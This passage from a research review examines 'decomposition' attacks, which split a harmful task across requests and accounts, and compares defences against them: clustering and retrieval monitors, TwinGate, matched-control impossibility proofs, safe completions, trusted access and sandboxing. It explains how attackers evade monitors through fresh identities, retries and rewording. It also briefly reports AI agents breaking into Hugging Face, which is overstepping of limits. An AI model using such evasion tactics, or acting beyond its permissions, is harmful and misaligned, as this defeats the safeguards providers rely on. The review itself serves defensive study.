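4. It adds up the highest suspicion scores in the cluster. If the total passes a threshold, the cluster goes to a language model for review. A high score on the new request alone also triggers a review.
5. The language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it.

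The fourth step lets several weak suspicions count together. Write s₁ to s_k for the k highest scores in a cluster. The review starts when

$$s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_k > T$$

and each of the k scores is also above some minimum. Suppose a standard monitor refuses anything that scores above 0.8. Three requests from three accounts that score 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 would all get answers. If they fall into one cluster with k = 3 and T = 1.2, their total of 1.35 sends them to review.

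Comparing each request with every earlier one would be too slow for live traffic, so the system compares it only with the cluster centres. Most requests never reach the language model in the fifth step, and about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

To test the clustering monitor, the researchers built an attack that spreads one cybersecurity task over many accounts. A standard monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks. The researchers mixed 50 such campaigns into records of harmless coding and web tasks, and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. Both monitors used the same language model.

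| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, stricter setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Comparing accounts clearly helped. At the stricter setting, the clustering monitor disrupted fewer than half as many harmless conversations for the same protection. But even the milder rate of 1.47% is a burden, since it means refusals in about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations in a stream with 272 attack conversations. Real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the researchers report that the clustering monitor's advantage over a standard monitor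 narrows as harmless traffic grows.

The background also consisted mostly of ordinary software and web tasks, not a set of matched controls, so the test doesn't measure how often the monitor would refuse a security engineer who needs the same help as the attacker.

Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that parts of one attack could land in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory and cause false alarms. The final design therefore checks several related clusters and keeps only the most suspicious requests in each. In the same exercise, the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts built up in other sessions, because people reuse variants of a jailbreak even when they switch accounts.

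Brown and colleagues conclude that stateful monitoring "helps to catch but does not solve distributed cyber misuse". It works when the parts of an attack leave enough similar, repeated evidence to form a cluster and harmless traffic doesn't hide that evidence.

### Finding parts that look unrelated

The parts of a split task may not resemble one another. For example, the clues that cross clue 17 might concern a river, a composer and a kind of fish. An embedding model that groups texts by meaning would put questions about these clues far apart, so the contestant's requests would not share a cluster.

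Liao and colleagues trained a small embedding model to group requests by the task they serve. It learned from pairs of requests, each pair taken from a task that had been split up, to give requests from the same task similar vectors and requests from different tasks more distant ones. When a new request arrives, the system searches a bank of past requests for the nearest matches. A guard model then reads the new request alongside these matches and decides whether they suggest a harmful task.

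The researchers tested this on tasks from DecomposedHarm, after rewording the requests so the system couldn't rely on shared phrases. Their retriever found more of the related requests than a general embedding model with over 25 times as many parameters. With Qwen3-8B as the guard, the share of harmful requests flagged rose from 52.1% with one retrieved match to 74.1% with five. About 91% of the flagged requests came from harmful tasks. If the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the false positive rate would be roughly 7%, which is far too high for automatic refusals.

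For comparison, the researchers also gave the guard five requests that they knew came from the same task. It then flagged 76.8% of the harmful requests, hardly more than with the retriever. Retrieval had therefore supplied much of the information the guard lacked, and the guard missed the remaining harmful requests largely because it failed to infer the harm from the evidence it had.

These results somewhat overstate the defence's effectiveness, because the bank contained all the other parts of each task, including later ones. A deployed monitor would have no related parts to retrieve when the first part arrives, and few when the second does.

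In another test, the researchers hid the parts among 50,000 real requests from WildChat. For 95.7% of the parts, the closest match was another part of the same task. Adding all the parts of 24 competing tasks lowered this only to 91.0%, but adding five similar-looking requests from other tasks for each part lowered it to 77.2%. Results were worst for harmful tasks, where none of the five retrievers found a correct closest match for more than 62.2% of the parts with both additions. The main difficulty was therefore resemblance to other people's requests, more than the volume of traffic.

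Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assume that the provider has no trustworthy information about accounts at all, and treat its traffic as one anonymous stream. TwinGate also learns to place the parts of a harmful task together. For a part a and another part b of the same task, training starts from the ratio

$$q(a,b) = \frac{e^{s(a,b)/\tau}}{\sum_{c \neq a} e^{s(a,c)/\tau}}$$

Here s(a,b) measures how nearly the vectors of a and b point in the same direction. The sum over c covers everything else in the training batch, including harmless requests, and τ controls how strongly the closest vectors dominate. Training minimises the average of −log q(a,b) over every b in the batch that belongs to the same task as a, including the original undivided request. This average falls as the vector of a moves towards the rest of its own task and away from all other requests. Only parts of harmful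 tasks serve as a, so training doesn't group harmless requests into clusters of their own.

TwinGate then decides in two stages. It first uses a second embedding model, which keeps its original training, to look for an almost identical earlier request. If it finds one, it repeats the decision it made on that request. Otherwise, TwinGate blocks the new request if the trained model places it close enough to any earlier request. The system does not check whether the requests so far would complete a harmful task.

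In tests on tasks it had not trained on, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In a related test, the first block came at about the third part on average, so attackers had usually already received one or two answers. TwinGate reduced the success rate of an attacker that kept generating new requests from about 99% without a defence to about 9%. Attackers that adapted to TwinGate, including one with a copy of its parameters, raised the rate to at most 18%.

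The 0.2% false positive rate is much lower than any in the clustering study, but the harmless traffic was also easier to classify. It came from general collections of instructions, and its users had no particular reason to want the same parts as an attacker. Suppose a contestant asks about one crossing clue and an honest solver then asks about another. If TwinGate has learned that these two questions belong to the same forbidden task, it blocks the solver because it can't distinguish that request from the contestant's next one.

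### The same traffic with and without an attack

Four months after the TwinGate paper, its lead author, Bowen Sun, and colleagues published the study that supplied the matched-control test in the previous section. In it, they also examine how well the best possible monitor could handle this problem. They assume it has every request so far, unlimited computing power, all the links between requests that the service can make, and perfect knowledge of which operation each request supplies. It lacks only the knowledge of who will combine the answers.

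Five accounts could each ask about a different clue that crosses clue 17. In one case, a contestant controls all five and copies the answers into a grid. In another, the accounts belong to five strangers, each stuck on one clue. The wording, timing and account details are identical in both cases. A monitor that starts in the same state and makes the same random choices, if any, must treat the first request the same way in both. Its record is then still the same, so the same is true of each later request. The monitor therefore can't distinguish the cases, however well it interprets the questions. If it answers all five, the contestant gets the prize word in the first case, but nobody gets it in the second.

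The researchers illustrate the consequences with a monitor that keeps a perfect tally of the operations it has supplied. When it kept one tally for all users, it stopped every attack but refused 22.34% of matched controls, because it added up answers that had gone to different people. When it kept a separate tally for each recognisable identity, it refused no matched controls, but attackers who used a fresh identity for each request always succeeded. A third monitor stopped every attack without refusing anyone else, but it relied on knowing who would combine the answers, which no real service knows.

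### How recognisable users help

A provider can still stop attacks while refusing few harmless requests if its harmless users are easy to recognise. Suppose the monitor picks one necessary operation in each task and refuses the first request for it from any group of accounts it hasn't seen before. It will then refuse an attacker who uses a new identity and tries only once. The number of harmless requests it refuses depends on how many harmless users also look new.

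Sun and colleagues compared two extremes on the same tasks and matched controls as before. In the favourable case, all the harmless requests for an operation come from a single stable group, such as a company whose staff the service can recognise. The monitor refuses that group once for each of the 91 tasks and then lets it through, so it stops every attack while refusing 0.80% of the matched controls. In the unfavourable case, each harmless user also arrives under an unfamiliar identity. The monitor then has to refuse every request for the chosen operations, so it refuses 17.54% of the matched controls, as in the previous section.

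The requests are identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the information the service has about its users. Most random arrangements between the two extremes were closer to the bad one. When the defender could refuse only 1% of matched controls, the median attack success rate was still about 80%.

### What repeated attempts do to the limit

So far the attacker has had one try at each operation. Let R be the number of tries, and let β be the share of matched-control requests that the monitor refuses, counting repeats. Let d be the share it would have to refuse to stop every task if nobody retried. For a monitor that can't tell attackers from matched controls on any attempt, Sun and colleagues prove that

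$$\text{lowest attack success} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\beta}{d\,[R - (R-1)\beta]}\right)$$

In the favourable arrangement, where d is 0.80%, if the defender refuses 1% of matched-control requests, no attack succeeds with one try. The lowest possible attack success rate rises to 37% with two tries and 92% with sixteen.

The limit gets worse because the monitor has to refuse an attacker on every attempt. An honest user it mistakes for an attacker also tries again, so each wrongly blocked person produces R refusals and uses up the 1% allowance much faster.

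The size of this effect depends on what the provider counts as a cost. If it counts people who never get an answer instead of counting refusals, and f is their share, the formula becomes

$$\text{lowest attack success} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{f}{d}\right)$$

and R disappears. Repeated attempts don't force the ideal monitor to lock out more people. They make it refuse the same people more often. For most users, getting no answer at all is probably worse than getting several refusals on the way to one, so the rise from zero to 92% somewhat overstates the extra harm to honest users.

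Another weakness of real monitors is that they may refuse a request in one form and allow it in another. In a set-up chosen to favour the defence, a filter based on word patterns let 8.75% of attacks succeed on the first try, and a monitor that tallied operations let none succeed. One retry raised both success rates to almost 99%. The attacker learns more from each attempt than the provider does, because a refusal shows which request failed but not whether the provider refused the right person.

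### Why the results disagree

The monitoring studies report useful protection and the proofs describe severe limits, but both can be right because they make different assumptions about the people sending the requests.

| Defence or analysis | Harmless requests | What links an attacker's requests | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account buffer | Parts of questions that models answer freely | The account | The provider denies further requests from a flagged user |
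| Clustering monitor | Ordinary coding and web tasks | Similar content and weak suspicion | One refusal counts as catching the campaign |
| Retrieval defence | Parts of harmless tasks, plus WildChat | A learned similarity between parts | Not tested |
| TwinGate | General instructions and split harmless tasks | A learned similarity between parts | The attacker can retry, but failed requests stay in memory |
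| Proofs by Sun and colleagues | Matched controls as well as ordinary traffic | Only the identities that the service can link | The attacker can retry each part |

The biggest difference between TwinGate's setting and that of the proofs is how many honest users want what the attacker wants. When few do, recognising the parts of a harmful task is nearly the same as recognising the attacker, so TwinGate could block anything near a suspicious cluster while blocking few honest users. The proofs cover the case where many honest users want every part the attacker needs.

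Repeated attempts also have different effects in the two lines of work. In the TwinGate experiments, each failed request added an example to the cluster and made the attacker's later requests easier to catch, so extra attempts gained the attacker little. In the proofs, matched controls leave the same traces as attackers, so a growing cluster does not help the monitor tell them apart. The definitions of success matter too. Counting a campaign as caught after one refusal makes sense if the provider then bans all the accounts involved, but if it refuses only that request, the attacker may ask again and still finish the task.

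Sun and colleagues also ran their own versions of the clustering monitor and TwinGate on the matched-control data. They required each system to refuse at most 1% of matched controls and 0.5% of ordinary requests. At thresholds chosen on separate data, neither stopped any attacks. The comparison disadvantages both systems, because the clustering monitor's judge was a model with only 2 billion parameters and TwinGate kept its original training. The first TwinGate test also cut each request to 64 tokens, a small fraction of its length. Fixing this helped TwinGate recognise relevant requests, but it still could not separate attackers from matched controls. Nearly every request in the dataset closely matched an earlier one, so no threshold that met the refusal limits was useful.

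The protection a real provider would get depends mainly on how many honest users want the same parts as attackers and how often attackers reuse accounts or wording. Researchers can't determine either from public data, and Liao and colleagues had no access to the private logs needed to estimate how common these attacks are. The attackers in the clustering study reused material between accounts, which suggests that monitors will catch many attackers. But a careful attacker who needs only common programming functions is much closer to the case in the proofs.

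### The privacy cost of a shared memory

A monitor that compares accounts has to store everyone's requests, including those of the great majority who never do anything suspicious. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention periods, access controls and auditing among the problems a provider would have to solve first. They describe their system as a tool for monitoring and choosing cases to examine, and say it isn't ready to run as a complete defence.

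The clustering monitor stores conversations and also shows excerpts from them to a language model when it judges another user's request. Someone could therefore get a refusal because of what strangers had asked. Liao and colleagues warn that this may happen when their system combines unrelated requests into an apparently harmful task. The provider would also find it hard to explain such a refusal without revealing part of the strangers' conversations.

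TwinGate searches vectors instead of text, but a vector still carries information about what a person asked. Sun and colleagues say that keeping vectors indefinitely would conflict with privacy principles and be impractical. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory held about 6 million requests before searches slowed sharply. At the test's rate of 1,000 requests per second, it would reach that number in 100 minutes. Merging similar entries let TwinGate keep most of its accuracy with a memory a quarter the size of the total traffic, but accuracy fell sharply at a tenth. Any limit on memory also limits how far back the monitor can look for related requests. A provider that deletes conversations after a week protects its users' privacy, but it can't connect a request with one made a month earlier.

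## Protections that do not depend on reading intent from a request

If a crossword contestant and a poet both ask for a five-letter synonym of "harbour", a provider can't tell from the requests which one is cheating. It can look for other evidence, such as proof of who a user is. Even without knowing a user's intent, it can limit the damage from answering the wrong person by giving less detail, restricting what an AI agent can do, or leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model.

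### Grading the answer instead of the request

Apparent intent is a poor guide to dual-use requests, whose answers serve both harmless and harmful purposes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording.

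Their alternative, safe-completion training, grades what the answer gives away. The model first imitates three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers a safer alternative. In reinforcement learning, one grading model then scores each response for safety, s, and another for helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

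$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer. Intent still plays some part, because OpenAI's policy tells the model to refuse anyone who states a harmful aim.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in whether they learned refusals or safe completions. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the safe-completion version gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and was about equally safe on the others. Human reviewers judged the two versions about equally safe on requests related to illicit behaviour, but found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version more helpful in 30%.

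The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 had safe-completion training and o3 had refusal training, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain all of the improvement.

However, removing the steps from an answer does not always make it safe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on harmless, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks. General answers that stayed on the risky topic were often unsafe because they could reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task were unsafe much less often. Small changes in wording could also change whether a model answered a dual-use prompt safely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the responses,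 including its own, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

Safe-completion training can make a split attack slower by reducing what each answer reveals, but it can't detect the attack. The grading models score a response using only the prompt and the response, so the training gives the model no information about what the user, or anyone else, has asked in other conversations. If someone asks for a synonym of "harbour", nothing in the prompt or a correct answer justifies a lower score.

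Some answers also have no useful general version. A programming function, for example, is of little use to an honest programmer unless it is complete enough to pass its tests. Even where a general version exists, it may be all an attacker needs, as Liao and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2 suggest.

Leaving out detail makes answers less useful to honest users. GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question omitted the figures and suggested consulting the manufacturer's data and a licensed technician, which would not help a user who is a licensed technician much. Recent biology tests of GPT-6 Astra show a similar tradeoff. According to OpenAI, the outside testing group SecureBio found that the model with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

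### Verified users and trusted access

A provider can refuse sensitive requests by default and make exceptions for people who prove who they are and why they need the answers. An attacker can't pass this check just by copying an honest user's wording. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered, the operators only had to claim that they worked for security firms.

In the earlier example, where two of 1,000 identical requests come from attackers, refusing everyone turns away 499 harmless users for each attacker. If 900 of the 998 harmless users are verified and neither attacker is, the provider can answer the 900 and refuse the rest, which turns away 98 harmless users, or 49 per attacker. If one attacker takes over a verified account, the provider still turns away 98 harmless users but stops only one attacker.

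OpenAI's cybersecurity programme is Daybreak, and its biology programme is Trusted Access for Biology Research. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. The table shows the arrangements in late 2026. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

| Programme or tier | Who can apply | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking vulnerabilities |
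| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cybersecurity models, and fewer refusals on more of the general models, including GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI biology research | Organisations | Higher-risk dual-use biology answers from general models |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Help with malware analysis, incident response and checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Help with authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
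| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Help with authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids |

An individual needs a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key to get Daybreak Blue, according to OpenAI's guide. Anthropic asks individuals for government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Its Red Team tier also requires evidence of professional security work, such as a testing accreditation, and the company reviews applications for its Specialized tier with the US government. Every tier still prohibits some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

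OpenAI asks organisations applying through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to show that the proposed research fits their institutional mission. They must have controls against misuse by their own staff, name someone to oversee access and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI separately reviews organisations for programming access to its life-sciences model, described in *GPT‑Rosalind*. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place at every tier of its cybersecurity programme.

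Approval greatly expands what users can do. In one of OpenAI's tests, Daybreak Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate for requests for proof-of-concept exploits (code showing that an attacker could use a flaw) from 5% to 90%. More advanced requests, such as those for chains of exploits, stayed almost entirely blocked. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them by default and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%.

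OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra with Blue and found similar gains on proof-of-concept exploits. But its current guide says that Blue users get only the standard safeguards on Astra, so those results don't reflect what Blue users can do with it now.

All these figures measure how much the programmes help approved users. Neither company's programme documents report how much misuse the checks prevent or how often an attacker gets approved. An identity check also can't show what each later request is for. OpenAI lists stolen accounts and use outside an approved scope among the remaining risks.

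Trusted access programmes cover only requests that the provider already treats as sensitive. An attacker who can split a task into ordinary programming questions never needs approval, so the programmes help most when a harmful task requires at least one request that the provider is willing to restrict.

Much of the burden falls on specialists who can't get approval. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across leading models. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's two higher tiers. To get Anthropic's Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Even organisations with Daybreak Red access need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest cybersecurity model.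 Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026) reports that only a small number of customers would get it at first.

Approved users also give up some privacy. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its programme, except some organisations, so that it can look for misuse.

### Investigating accounts after the fact

OpenAI's safety plan for GPT-6 Astra covers attackers who combine "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". When an account passes a risk threshold, automated systems, and sometimes a person, examine it more closely. Repeated attempts to chain exploits can count against an account even if each request has a legitimate use.

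An investigation, like a stateful monitor, uses an account's history instead of a single request, but it can take longer and lead to a wider range of responses. OpenAI can watch the account more closely, limit what it can do, ban it, or suggest that the user apply for trusted access. OpenAI can also switch Astra to the stricter refusal boundary, which blocks most of the dual-use cybersecurity help that the standard policy allows. A separate identifier for each end user lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off everyone who uses the same app.

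Banning accounts after a few refusals, and requiring payment or identification to open new ones, also gives attackers fewer chances to learn from repeated attempts. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, an attacker that adapted using only the record of which requests passed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that used a fixed approach.

The weakness of investigation is that it takes time. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts behind the espionage campaign, but only after the group had broken into several organisations. A late ban may still prevent the next attack, but the attacker keeps any dangerous answers the model has already given.

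OpenAI gives no figures for how many attacks its enforcement stops or how many innocent accounts it restricts. It calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. Investigators also need stored records, so more effective enforcement tends to mean less privacy. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as one possible source of evidence. These could let users prove facts about themselves, such as having passed an identity check, without revealing their names.

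### Limiting what agents can do

Permissions can stop a harmful action without anyone working out why the user wants it. They could stop the employee who asked an office system to publish customer data on a dashboard that board members could view on personal devices. If the system's agents have no permission to send customer data outside the company, they can't complete the last step, however the employee divides up the work. This avoids both the inference gap and the information gap, but only for harms that someone anticipated when setting the permissions.

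OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments without access to sensitive systems or the open internet. Customers can also specify which systems an agent may touch and have an automated reviewer check any action that needs extra permission. In announcing these measures, OpenAI didn't report how much misuse they prevent. Sandboxes can also fail, and OpenAI tells customers to test theirs regularly. It tightened its own training and testing controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

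OpenAI has also trained a model to look for exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set, as *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes. Such training can support a permission system, but unlike a technical barrier, it works only if the model behaves as intended.

Permissions restrain an attacker only if the attacker doesn't control them. An employer can limit what a malicious employee, like the attacker in MOSAIC-Bench, does through the company's coding agent, but someone who runs an agent on their own computer can grant it every permission there. Limits on actions also do little to prevent misuse of answers that a person can use directly. Even if the crossword assistant can't submit contest entries, the contestant can still copy its answers into the grid.

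Restrictions also make agents less useful for honest work. An agent without internet access can't look up a recent vulnerability, and one that needs approval for many actions takes longer to finish.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can try to make a model unable to help, whoever asks and however they phrase the request. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or use "unlearning", further training to remove knowledge the model already has. Neither method closes any of the three gaps, but both reduce what an attacker can learn if the model answers by mistake.

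In *Decomposition*, Palisade Research objects to unlearning as a protection because split tasks use "common domain knowledge", which unlearning would leave in place. The page gives no test results, but Sun and colleagues' main dataset offers some indirect support. Each part of its tasks is a function that also has harmless uses, so removing a model's ability to write those functions would make it worse at programming for all users.

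The objection is weaker for tasks that depend on specialised facts, such as the biology questions that Brown and colleagues used to test split attacks. If a task depends on a rare laboratory detail, removing that detail could stop the task even when every request looks innocent, though a model that can search the web might still find it.

Knowledge removal requires no identity checks or stored conversations, so it has little effect on users' privacy. But it withholds the knowledge from vaccine researchers as well as attackers, and verifying a researcher can't restore it. The provider would need to offer vetted users a second model that retains the knowledge.

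### Models that anyone can download

A provider can check identities, store requests and ban accounts only on its own service. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers need no account, and they can use a version without refusals, as several of the attackers in these studies did. They also choose the model's tools and permissions. Only knowledge removal carries over to the downloaded copy, which also lacks whatever the developer left out. A user can still try to restore that knowledge by training the model further or giving it documents to read.

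If a downloaded model can do a whole harmful task, the attacker doesn't need the provider. If the model can do all but one difficult part, the provider's safeguards matter only for that part.

As downloadable models improve, attackers will need a provider's help with fewer tasks. If a provider keeps restricting tasks that downloadable models can do, it will still turn away honest users who depend on its service, while attackers can get the same help from a downloaded model.
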